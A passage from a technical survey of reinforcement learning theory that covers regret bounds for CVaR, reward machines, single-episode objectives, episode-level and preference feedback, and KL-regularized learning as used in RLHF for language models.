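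With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the Bernstein version of UCBVI has a CVaR of regret (the average regret over the worst fraction τ of outcomes) of at most order H√(SAK)·log(1/τ), whatever the prior. The agent sets the failure probability δ of its confidence bounds to τ/(HK). Outcomes where the bounds fail then make up at most 1/(HK) of the worst fraction τ, and since regret never exceeds HK, they add at most 1 to the CVaR. For the hardest prior over a family of three-state environments, every algorithm has a CVaR of at least order H√(AK·log(1/τ)) once K is large enough. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, moving from the worst 10% of outcomes to the worst 1% raises the leading term of the upper bound by only about 6%.

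## Objectives on whole trajectories, and feedback given once per episode (2020–2026)

For CVaR, the agent has to remember only one running number. Other objectives depend on the path in more complicated ways, for example on whether a robot picked up an item before it reached the delivery point. If the agent knows how such a score is computed, the general bound for trajectory scores implies that learning is no harder than for expected reward, and planning is the hard part. If the agent sees its score only after the episode ends, it also has to work out which states and actions earned the score, even when the score is an ordinary sum of rewards.

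### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks progress on a task. Each transition in the environment produces an event, such as "item collected", that moves the machine from one of its states to another, and the reward depends on that move. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward only if it collects an item and then delivers it. The machine's moves can be random. In the example, the item is not ready 20% of the time, and the delivery point is busy 10% of the time.

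The robot's position alone does not determine the best action, but its position and the machine's state together do. Backward induction therefore works on pairs of the two. With S positions and U machine states there are SU pairs, and an algorithm that treats each pair as an unrelated state has worst-case regret of at least order √(H²USAK). (Here rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and transitions are the same at every step.)

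Lin and Zhang assume that the agent knows the machine and has to learn only how its position changes. One visit to a position then improves the estimates for every machine state, just as one visit served every budget under CVaR. Their algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, first averages the next value over the machine's next states, using the known probabilities. This leaves a function of the next position only, and the exploration bonus depends on the variance of that function. The regret is of order

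√(H²SAK) + H²S²A^1.5,

up to logarithms and a smaller term. The first part is the best possible for S states without any machine. It dominates after about 400,000 episodes with 10 positions, 2 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The regret bound depends on the number of machine states only through a logarithm. In principle, one could therefore turn any known trajectory score into a machine with one state per history. The logarithm of the number of histories is of order H·log(SA), so the regret would grow by a factor of about H, but planning would take time exponential in H. Reward machines are useful when the task needs little memory. A machine that records which of n rooms a robot has visited needs 2ⁿ states, which is 4 for two rooms and about a million for twenty.

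In Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, the agent has to learn the machine's probabilities too. In their laundry example, the washing machine starts with probability 0.95 if the agent has an access card and 0.01 if it does not. They study one long run with average reward, as in UCRL2, and prove a regret bound of order

D·√((U²E + S²A)·T),

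where D is the diameter of the combined process and E is the largest number of events that matter in any machine state. UCRL2 on the combined process would give D·U·S·√(AT). With 100 positions, 4 actions, 10 machine states and 3 events, the new bound is about ten times smaller. Optimistic planning is harder, however, because the probability of each combined transition is a product of two unknowns. The joint search is NP-hard in general, so Bourel and colleagues replace the set of plausible models with a surrogate that linear programming can handle.

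Lin and Zhang describe a method that explores without any reward and can then find a policy within ε of the best, apart from the planner's error, for any trajectory score between 0 and G specified afterwards. It needs on the order of S⁵A³H²G²/ε² episodes, plus a term of order 1/ε. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, G = 1 and ε = 0.1, the main term is eight billion.

### Scoring one episode or the average of many

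The algorithms for convex objectives in earlier sections maximise a function of the average visits over infinitely many episodes. Mutti and colleagues object that an agent often gets only one episode, or a few. In the two-route example, the highest entropy is 1.085 nats for visits averaged over episodes but 0 for visits in a single episode. By Jensen's inequality, a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function, so the infinite-episode objective is never lower than the average value over single episodes. It can be much higher, even when the agent knows the environment perfectly.

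The best policy can also depend on the objective. Suppose each episode consists of two trips through the example. A coin toss picks the route on the first trip, and the agent picks it on the second. The entropy of the two final states is log 2 (0.693) if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Second trip | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble with probability 0.82 | 1.085 | 0.48 |
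| Always gamble | 1.067 | 0.51 |
| Take the route not taken before | 1.030 | 0.69 |

The two objectives rank these policies in opposite orders. Taking the other route always produces two different final states, but the agent must remember its first trip to do so. Without memory, the agent can do no better than always gambling.

In work on entropy, Mutti and colleagues prove that memory strictly helps in a single episode whenever every optimal memoryless policy must randomise in the state the agent has reached. These policies randomise there because the best action depends on the agent's history, which a memoryless policy can't use.

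Mutti and colleagues test this in very small environments in their paper on convex reinforcement learning. The policy they optimised for a single episode visited all states equally often in every run of the exploration task, and it matched the expert's visit frequencies exactly in the imitation task. The policies they optimised for the average over infinitely many episodes missed these targets in some runs.

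Planning for one episode takes a lot of computation, but the agent may not need its entire history. If the score depends only on how often the agent visits each state, a record of the visit counts is enough and behaves like a known reward machine. With 10 states and 20 steps, there are about 30 million possible records, compared with 10²⁰ sequences of states. The number of records still grows exponentially when states and steps increase together, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

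Mutti and colleagues set this cost aside in their regret theorem by assuming a planning oracle that returns an optimal policy for any given model and objective. They also assume that the objective is a weighted sum of d known features of the episode's visit frequencies, with unknown weights whose vector has length at most B. The regret is then of order

d^3.5·B^1.5·H²·S·√(AK).

The number of features matters because the proof reuses an algorithm for learning from one label per episode. Entropy is a known function, so the agent has no weights to learn, and the general bound for trajectory scores gives a smaller bound of S·log S·√(AHK). With an oracle, optimizing single-episode entropy therefore needs hardly more data than optimizing expected reward.

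### Seeing only the total reward

Suppose the objective is expected reward again, but the agent never sees individual rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) give the example of a self-driving car, where a person may be willing to rate a whole drive but not every moment of it.

The agent knows which state-action pairs it visited, so each episode gives one linear equation for the unknown rewards. If visiting X twice and Y once gives a total reward of 2.1, and visiting X once and Y twice gives 1.5, then X is worth 0.9 and Y is worth 0.3. When the totals are noisy, the agent estimates the rewards by least squares. It regresses on its actual visits rather than those its model predicted, so errors in the estimated transitions don't distort the estimated rewards.

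Optimism is harder with feedback once per episode than with a separate reward at each step. If state-action pairs X and Y always occurred together, the agent could estimate the sum of their rewards well but neither reward on its own, so a separate bonus for each state-action pair would be misleading. The right bonus depends on the whole occupancy measure q and is proportional to √(qᵀM⁻¹q), where the matrix M records which state-action pairs occurred together in past episodes. This bonus is convex in q, and maximising a convex function over a polytope is NP-hard in general, so feedback once per episode can make planning hard even when the objective is expected total reward. If the agent could solve this maximisation problem and already knew the transitions, its regret would be of order SAH√K.

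Efroni and colleagues avoid the hard maximisation by adding random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise in directions where the estimates are less certain. Backward induction then finds the best policy for the perturbed rewards. When the transitions are unknown, they also add a UCBVI-style bonus of order H/√N to each state-action pair. The perturbed rewards can be too low, so the planned value can fall below the optimum, but the proof only requires it to be at least the optimum with a fixed probability.

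For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, transitions that are the same at every step, and SA ≥ H, the regret is of order

S²A^1.5·√(H³K).

With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this bound is 200 times the best possible bound with separate rewards, so guaranteeing the same average regret takes 40,000 times as many episodes. A factor of √(SA), about 4.5, comes from using noise instead of exact optimism. Efroni and colleagues left open how much of the rest is unavoidable.

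### One success label per episode

Even a numerical total for an episode can be hard to assign. For example, it is easy to check whether a robot has folded a pile of clothes, but hard to say how many points it deserves. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021), the agent receives only a label at the end of each episode, 1 for success or 0 for failure, and maximises the expected number of successes.

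They assume a logistic model. Each trajectory τ has a list φ(τ) of d known features, and the probability of success is

μ(w·φ(τ)), where μ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The weights w are unknown. The length of φ(τ) is at most 1 and that of w is at most a known number B.

The best policy may need memory even if w·φ(τ) is a sum of contributions from separate steps, because μ is nonlinear. Suppose the agent's sum so far is −3, and it can either leave it there or add 2 or −2 with equal probability. Leaving it gives a 5% chance of success, and taking the risk gives 14%. If the sum so far is +3, leaving it gives 95% and taking the risk gives only 86%. The agent should therefore take the risk at −3 but not at +3, so it needs to remember its sum.

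The confidence set now has to cover both the weights and the transitions. Before each episode, the agent

1. estimates w by logistic regression on all past labels;
2. estimates the transitions from its visit counts;
3. gives every possible trajectory an optimistic score, which is its estimated success probability plus a bonus for unfamiliar features (capped at 1), plus a bonus for each rarely tried state-action pair on it;
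4. finds the history-dependent policy with the highest expected score in the estimated model.

The standard regret argument survives with these two kinds of width. The transition bonuses add up as before. The widths of the feature bonuses add up to order √(dK), because each label reduces the uncertainty in the direction of that trajectory's features, and there are only d independent directions. The regret is at most of order

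[H√((H+S)SA) + H² + √(κd)·(d³ + B^1.5)]·√K,

up to logarithms and a term that hardly grows with K. The first two terms are the cost of learning the transitions. They are larger than necessary, since the general bound for scores between 0 and 1 would give S√(AHK).

The last term comes from having to learn w from the labels. The number κ is the largest value of 1/μ′ and grows like e^B. It is large when some trajectories almost always succeed or almost always fail, because their labels provide little information about w. With 10 features and B = 5, κ is about 150, and this term alone exceeds K, the largest possible regret, until about 1.5 billion episodes.

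The bound also doesn't account for the computing time of step 4, which may be exponential. Chatterji and colleagues give a polynomial-time version for features that are sums over steps. It replaces the feature bonus with a sum of per-step bonuses, so the planner only has to track a few running sums. But these bonuses can stay large when the agent has learned only the combined effect of several steps, as with X and Y above. The method therefore assumes that some policy can reach every direction of the feature space, and makes the agent explore all of them with probability t^(−1/3) in episode t. This raises the regret from order √K to order K^(2/3), or from 1,000 to 10,000 for a million episodes, ignoring other factors.

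### Comparing two trajectories

People often find it easier to compare two attempts than to rate one. In *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021), the agent chooses two policies in each round, runs each once, and learns which trajectory a judge prefers. Each trajectory τ has a score w·φ(τ), and the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability μ(w·φ(τ₁) − w·φ(τ₂)), where μ is the logistic function. A trajectory with a score of 2 therefore beats one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. Regret is the best policy's expected score minus the average of the two chosen policies' expected scores.

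Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any preference, so the agent can learn only differences between scores. It also can't rely on playing the policy it estimates to be best twice, because two trajectories from the same policy may give little information about how that policy compares with others. As with success labels, the confidence set for w is an ellipsoid around a logistic estimate, but its shape depends on the feature differences between the two trajectories in each past pair.

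The number of history-dependent policies is more than exponential, so a proof that handled each one separately would give a useless bound. Pacchiano and colleagues consider only policies that are optimal for some score of the assumed form, and show that the logarithm of the number needed to approximate them all is polynomial. For K rounds, the regret is of order S·H·d·√K with known transitions and

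(√d + H² + S)·√(dK) + √(SAHK)

with unknown ones. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and 10 features, these are about 1,000√K and 370√K. The known-transition bound can't be tight there, because an agent that knows the transitions could always ignore its knowledge.

The logistic model implies that preferences are consistent. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, allow preferences that are cyclic or change arbitrarily between episodes, but the agent gets a comparison at every step instead of one between whole trajectories. In each state, it shows a user two items, such as recommendations, and learns which one the user prefers. The pair also influences the next state. Cyclic preferences may have no underlying score, so Tsuchiya and colleagues rate each item by its Borda score, the probability that it beats an item drawn at random.

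To estimate Borda scores, the agent has to show random pairs, including poor ones. If it does so in a fraction ρ of episodes, it loses about ρK in reward, and errors in the estimates add about √(K/ρ) to the regret. Setting ρ = K^(−1/3) balances the two losses and gives regret of order K^(2/3), which is provably optimal. With n items, S states at each step and known transitions, the lowest achievable regret is of order (H⁴Sn)^(1/3)·K^(2/3) for large K, up to logarithms. Learning the transitions adds only terms of order √K.

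The table lists the regret for unknown transitions, omitting constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. Total reward is at most H in the first row, and labels are 0 or 1 in the second and third.

| Feedback | Method | Regret | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Efroni and colleagues | S²A^1.5·√(H³K) | backward induction |
| Success or failure | Chatterji and colleagues | [H√((H+S)SA) + H² + √(κd)·(d³ + B^1.5)]·√K | may be exponential |
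| Success or failure, all features reachable | Chatterji and colleagues | order K^(2/3) | polynomial time |
| Preferred trajectory | Pacchiano and colleagues | (√d + H² + S)·√(dK) + √(SAHK) | search over policies with memory |
| Preferred item at each step | Tsuchiya and colleagues | (H⁴Sn)^(1/3)·K^(2/3) | convex program |

### When a total is exponentially less informative

The methods for totals, labels and trajectory preferences all rely on a simple formula for the score. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, ask what is possible without one. The objective is expected total reward, the total is at most 1, and the agent sees only a noisy version of it. The agent starts with a class of candidate value functions f and a class of candidate reward functions R. In each round, it chooses the f and R that maximise

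λ·(value of the start state under f) − (error of f in the Bellman equation with rewards R) − (error of R in predicting the observed totals).

The first term provides the optimism, and λ sets its weight. The agent then plays H episodes. In the hth episode, it follows f's greedy policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy afterwards, which helps separate the contributions of different steps.

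Chen and colleagues show that fitting R to the totals first and then planning optimistically with it can fail forever. The fitted reward function may match all the data so far and still be wrong in a way that keeps the agent from visiting the states that would reveal the error. Greedy planning fails in the same way when an agent loses one gamble and never gambles again.

With the joint choice, the agent finds a policy within ε of the best after on the order of

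C·d·H³/ε²

episodes, where d measures the size of the two classes. (This is a bound on the data needed for one good policy, not on regret.) The coverability C measures how different the policies' visits are. It is the smallest number for which a single distribution over state-action pairs at each step, multiplied by C, is at least as large as every policy's visit probabilities. In a problem with S states and A actions it is at most SA, however complicated the rewards are. The bound is only about H times what a comparable algorithm needs with separate rewards.

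The optimisation over f and R is computationally hard, but it simplifies when transitions are deterministic. Each reward then equals Q(s,a) − V(s′) by the Bellman equation, so the total reward is the sum of these differences along the path. The agent can fit a value function to the totals without a separate reward function.

Preferences between trajectories lead to a similar bound, with constants that depend on how noisy the preferences are. The agent compares its trajectories with those of the reference policy and is optimistic about its advantage over that policy rather than its absolute value.

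When coverability is large, an agent that sees only the total reward can need many more episodes. Chen and colleagues construct problems with two steps, known transitions and rewards that depend on d unknown parameters. An agent that sees the reward at each step needs about d²/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best policy, while one that sees only the total needs a number exponential in d to get within 0.1.

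This can happen because informative rewards may cancel in the sum. For illustration, let the agent's first action be a direction a in d-dimensional space, let w be an unknown direction, and write x = w·a, where both vectors have length 1. Suppose the rewards at the two steps are

¼·(1 + x + max(0, x − ½)) and ¼·(1 − x).

Either reward reveals x, so, ignoring noise, an agent that sees the individual rewards can find w from about d different actions. But their sum is ½ + ¼·max(0, x − ½), which equals ½ for every action with x ≤ ½. In 100 dimensions, only about one direction in 20 million gives any other value, and a failed attempt gives almost no information about where to look next. The coverability bound still holds, but C is exponential in d because no single distribution covers all the directions well.

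Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find a similar divide for agents that learn from a fixed collection of old episodes. If the objective is expected total reward, rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, and the data cover the best policy well, an agent that sees only each episode's total needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes. This is H times as many as it would need if it saw each step's reward, and a matching lower bound shows that the extra factor is unavoidable. The hard cases have deterministic transitions and only two actions, so the extra factor comes from compressing H rewards into one number.

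Ren and Xie prove that the agent may need about 2^H episodes of H steps if an episode counts as a success only when every step succeeds. If one of two actions is right at each of 20 steps and the actions in the old episodes were random, only about one episode in a million succeeded, and all the others are labeled 0. With a label for each step, a few dozen episodes would be enough. An agent that already knew the right actions could easily plan for this objective using a reward machine with two states, "no failure so far" and "failed".

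## Expected reward with a penalty for leaving a reference policy (2024–2026)

Risk measures and feedback given once per episode usually make learning harder than it is for expected reward. A penalty for departing from a known policy can make it easier. The agent has a reference policy π₀ and maximises

E[ Σₕ rₕ(sₕ,aₕ) − (1/η)·Σₕ log( πₕ(aₕ|sₕ)/π₀(aₕ|sₕ) ) ].

In each state, the expected logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's action probabilities and the reference policy's. A larger η means a weaker penalty. Regret is measured in penalised value.

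*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) states that nearly all training of language models from human feedback uses this objective. The state is a prompt, the action is a response, and the reference is the model before this stage of training. The penalty limits the loss of the model's existing abilities. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) also treats each word fragment as a separate action. The state is then the text so far, and the transitions are deterministic.

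### The best policy

For a single step, define

π⋆(a) = π₀(a)·exp(η·r(a))/Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a)·exp(η·r(a)).

Solving for the reward gives r(a) = (1/η)·log(Z·π⋆(a)/π₀(a)). When we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, and the value of any policy π is

(1/η)·log Z − (1/η)·Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/π⋆(a)).

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the divergence of π from π⋆, which is zero only if the two are equal. So the best policy is π⋆, known as the Gibbs policy, and the objective for any other policy is lower by exactly its divergence from π⋆ divided by η.

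In the two-route example, suppose the reference policy picks a route by tossing a fair coin. With η = 10, the weights of "gamble" and "sure" are e⁶ and e⁵, so the best policy gambles 73% of the time. With η = 1 it gambles 52% of the time, and with η = 100 it almost always gambles.

Over several steps, the agent can plan with the same recursion as Greedy MD-CURL, using the reference in place of the previous policy. The value of a state is

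Vₕ(s) = (1/η)·log Σ π₀(a|s)·exp(η·Qₕ(s,a)).

This is the risk-seeking exponential utility, applied to the reference policy's choice of action, while next states are still averaged in the ordinary way. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this avoids the exponential sample complexity of learning with exponential utility.

### Why regret can grow like log K

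The standard regret argument applies unchanged. The penalty depends only on the policy, so it cancels when we compare the policy's planned and true values, and the regret is of order √K. But the resulting bound includes estimation errors in full, even though the Gibbs policy changes smoothly with them.

Take η = 10 again, and suppose the agent knows the value of the sure route but underestimates the gamble's value of 0.6. If its estimate is too low by 0.1, it gambles half the time and loses 0.012 in penalised value. An error of 0.05 loses 0.0028, and an error of 0.025 loses 0.0007. Halving the error divides the loss by slightly more than four. For a small error e, the loss is about

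(η/2)·p(1 − p)·e²,

where p = 0.73 is the best probability of gambling. Without the penalty, the agent would choose one route outright, and an error slightly larger than the gap between the routes would lose the whole gap. The worst-case loss is then proportional to the error.

After N gambles, the squared error of the estimate is 0.24/N on average, so the agent loses about 0.24/N per episode. It gambles in about 73% of episodes, so after k episodes N is about 0.73k. Summing over K episodes gives a regret of roughly 0.32·log K, or 4.5 for a million episodes. The usual rate comes from summing 1/√N, which gives about 2,000 over a million terms, compared with about 14 for 1/N.

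This regret is low partly because the benchmark has changed. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may still do poorly on ordinary regret. The best penalised policy in the example takes the sure route 27% of the time, so over a million episodes it earns about 27,000 fewer units of reward than always gambling.

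### What optimism contributes

Zhao and colleagues proved the first logarithmic regret bounds for this objective without assuming that the reference already covers every useful action. Their bandit algorithm, KL-UCB, handles one-step problems in which the agent sees a context, such as a prompt, before acting. The agent fits a reward function to its data by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertain actions, and plays the Gibbs policy for the resulting optimistic rewards. If the true reward function is one of M candidates, the regret over K rounds is of order

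η·d·log(MK).

Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often new observations can still surprise the agent.

The proof uses optimism differently from the standard argument. Let D(a) be the optimistic reward of an action minus its true reward. The mean value theorem bounds the loss by η times the average of D² under the Gibbs policy for some rewards between the true and optimistic ones. The agent never plays that policy, so its data may not cover the actions that policy chooses. But if D is never negative, moving towards the optimistic rewards shifts probability to the actions with the largest D. The average of D² is therefore highest under the policy the agent plays, and the sum of the squared bonuses under that policy grows logarithmically.

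This step can fail if the agent underestimates an action. Suppose the agent has gambled once and failed, so it values gambling at 0. With η = 10, it then gambles with probability 0.0067. Under its own policy, η times the average squared error is only 0.024, but the agent loses 0.127 per episode.

### Changing the policy one step at a time

In episodic problems, the usual value-difference lemma adds up the errors themselves, which again gives a √K regret bound. Zhao and colleagues instead compare a sequence of policies, in which mixture h follows the agent's policy for the first h steps and the optimal policy afterwards. Mixture 0 is the optimal policy and mixture H is the agent's policy, so the regret of an episode is the sum of the H differences in value between neighbouring mixtures.

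Two neighbours differ in their choice of action at only one step, and both act optimally afterwards. Their difference is therefore the loss in a one-step problem whose rewards are the optimal values Q⋆. The one-step proof bounds it by η times the average squared error of the planned Q. That error is in turn at most the expected sum of the surpluses from that step onward. The square of a sum of H numbers is at most H times the sum of their squares, and there are H differences to bound, so the proof picks up a factor of H². Their algorithm, KL-LSVI-UCB, has regret of order

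η·H²·d·log(MHK),

where d is summed over the H steps and M now counts the candidate value and bonus functions. The optimal values lie between 0 and 1, and the transitions may vary with the step. The candidates must include Q⋆ and the result of a Bellman update on any candidate.

Zhao and colleagues say that multiplying the bound by H extends it to rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. This is correct if η is also rescaled, but if η stays fixed, the factor is H² because the loss is quadratic in the error.

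With separate values for every state and action, d is about HSA and log M is about SA, so the bound is roughly ηH³S²A². For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and η = 10, √(HSAK), the best possible rate without a penalty, exceeds this bound only after about 80 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to candidates that only approximate the truth, which adds terms for the approximation error.

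Zhao and colleagues left the extra dependence on H as an open problem. Liu has since found the right dependence for an easier setting, in which the agent can query a simulator for any state-action pair. With discounted rewards between 0 and 1 per step and an effective horizon H, getting within ε of the best penalised value takes on the order of

SA·H³/(ε·max(ε, 1/η))

samples, up to logarithms, plus a term of order SAH. No algorithm can do better unless ε is so large that the problem becomes trivial. Earlier bounds with a 1/ε rate had H⁵. Bounding the squared error separately at every step would give H⁴, but errors at successive states are linked by a Bellman equation. Liu uses this link to bound their combined variance, much as the law of total variance does for UCBVI. The best dependence on H for online learning in episodes is still unknown.

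### When the square root returns

Ji and colleagues determined how the rate depends on the strength of the penalty for a bandit with A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Their version of KL-UCB uses the familiar bonus of order 1/√N. Apart from logarithms in A and 1/δ, its regret over K rounds is at most of order

- ηA·log²K if η is below √(K/A),
- √(AK·log K) if η is above √(K/A).

The Gibbs policy starts to change sharply when estimated rewards differ by about 1/η. After k rounds, the estimation errors are about √(A/k). While they exceed 1/η, the policy mostly chooses the action with the highest estimated reward, and the regret per round is about as large as the error. This phase lasts about η²A rounds and produces regret of about ηA. Afterwards, the regret per round is quadratic in the error and falls like ηA/k, so the remaining rounds up to K add about ηA·log(K/(η²A)). With two actions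 and η = 100, the first phase lasts about 20,000 rounds.

The lower bounds nearly match the upper bounds. Every algorithm has regret of at least order ηA·log(K/(η²A)) on some problem when the penalty is strong, and √(AK), up to a factor of log A, when it is weak. For the strong penalty, Ji and colleagues use a problem in which half of the actions are uncertain, so that mistakes about all of them add up. The usual hard bandit problem, which hides one good action among A, is too easy in this case because the best policy stays close to the reference and plays the hidden action only about once in A rounds. They conjecture that the remaining factor of log K arises because their upper bound holds with high probability instead of on average.

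A designer can't use the penalty to reduce regret for ordinary reward below order √K. With a uniform reference, the penalty changes a policy's value by at most (log A)/η per round. To keep the total change over K rounds below √(AK), η must be at least (log A)√(K/A), which is in the range where regret grows like √K.

### Whether the agent needs optimism at all

One failed gamble could end a greedy agent's exploration if there were no penalty, but an agent with the penalty never stops gambling completely. With η = 10, it gambles again after about 150 episodes on average, by which time it has lost about 19 units of penalised value. With η = 1, it still gambles in 38% of episodes after the failure.

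*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bounds regret using the fact that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the Gibbs policy plays every action between e^(−η) and e^η times as often as the reference does. The agent faces one-step problems and learns from comparisons between its own action and one drawn from the reference. It simply plays the best policy for its current estimates. The regret bound grows like log K if the true preference model is among a finite set of candidates, but it contains an extra factor of e^η. In simulations with η = 1 and six actions, the greedy agent's regret was slightly higher than that of optimistic agents.

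Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a short proof for ordinary reward feedback. The loss is again at most η times the average squared error under some Gibbs policy. Any two Gibbs policies differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) in how often they play an action, so data from every earlier policy limit this error. After k rounds it is of order e^(2η)·log(MK)/k, and summing over rounds gives

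η·e^(2η)·log K·log(MK).

This bound doesn't contain the eluder dimension, so it is better than KL-UCB's when e^(2η)·log K is below d. For a million rounds, that requires d above about 100 when η = 1, and above about 7 billion when η = 10.

The bound seems to overestimate how quickly greedy sampling gets worse as η grows. Wang and colleagues tested values of η from 0.5 to 2,000 on a problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. The greedy agent had much lower regret for small and moderate η, and KL-UCB did better when η was so large that the penalty was very weak. Bonuses also make the agent try actions whose rewards it has already estimated well enough.

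The table omits constants and most logarithms that don't involve K.

| Problem | Method | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A actions, η below √(K/A) | KL-UCB, Ji and colleagues | ηA·log²K |
| A actions, η below √(K/A) | lower bound | ηA·log(K/(η²A)) |
| A actions, η above √(K/A) | KL-UCB, Ji and colleagues | √(AK·log K) |
| Contexts, M candidates | KL-UCB, Zhao and colleagues | ηd·log(MK) |
| Contexts, M candidates | greedy, Wang and colleagues | ηe^(2η)·log K·log(MK) |
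| Episodes | KL-LSVI-UCB, Zhao and colleagues | ηH²d·log(MHK) |

### When the reference rarely takes good actions

The exponential factor becomes a real problem when a good action is rare under the reference policy but valuable enough to justify the penalty. Suppose an episode is a corridor of 20 states with two actions in each. One action leads onward and the other leads to a dead end, and reaching the end of the corridor earns a reward of 1. A reference policy that chooses uniformly at random reaches the end about once in a million episodes. The policy that always chooses correctly has a divergence of 20·log 2, or about 13.9, from this reference. With η = 28, the penalty is 13.9/28, or about 0.5, so the best policy still has a value of about 0.5.

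A greedy agent that has seen no reward values all actions equally and follows the reference policy, so it needs about a million episodes to reach the end once. An optimistic agent that knows the transitions are deterministic rules out each dead end after one visit, so it reaches the end within a few dozen episodes.

Xie and colleagues prove that such failures can occur even with two actions and one step. They study online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between its own responses, without a separate reward model. For some reference policies, there is a constant probability that every policy online DPO produces in the first ½·exp(η/8) rounds is at least 1/8 worse than the best policy. With η = 200, that is 36 billion rounds. This is consistent with the logarithmic bounds for greedy sampling because the constants in those bounds also grow exponentially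 with η.

XPO adds one term to the DPO objective that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference. Because a policy trained by DPO implicitly represents a value function, this term amounts to optimism about other responses, without constructing a confidence set. For deterministic transitions, the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially with η.

In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) find the same problem when preferences can be cyclic and no reward function represents them. A standard method that samples only from its current policy can make no real progress for a number of rounds exponential in η. They remove this dependence by also sampling from a second policy, chosen to expose comparisons the agent has not yet learned. Such methods cannot help with an action that the reference policy never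 takes, because the penalty for taking it is infinite.
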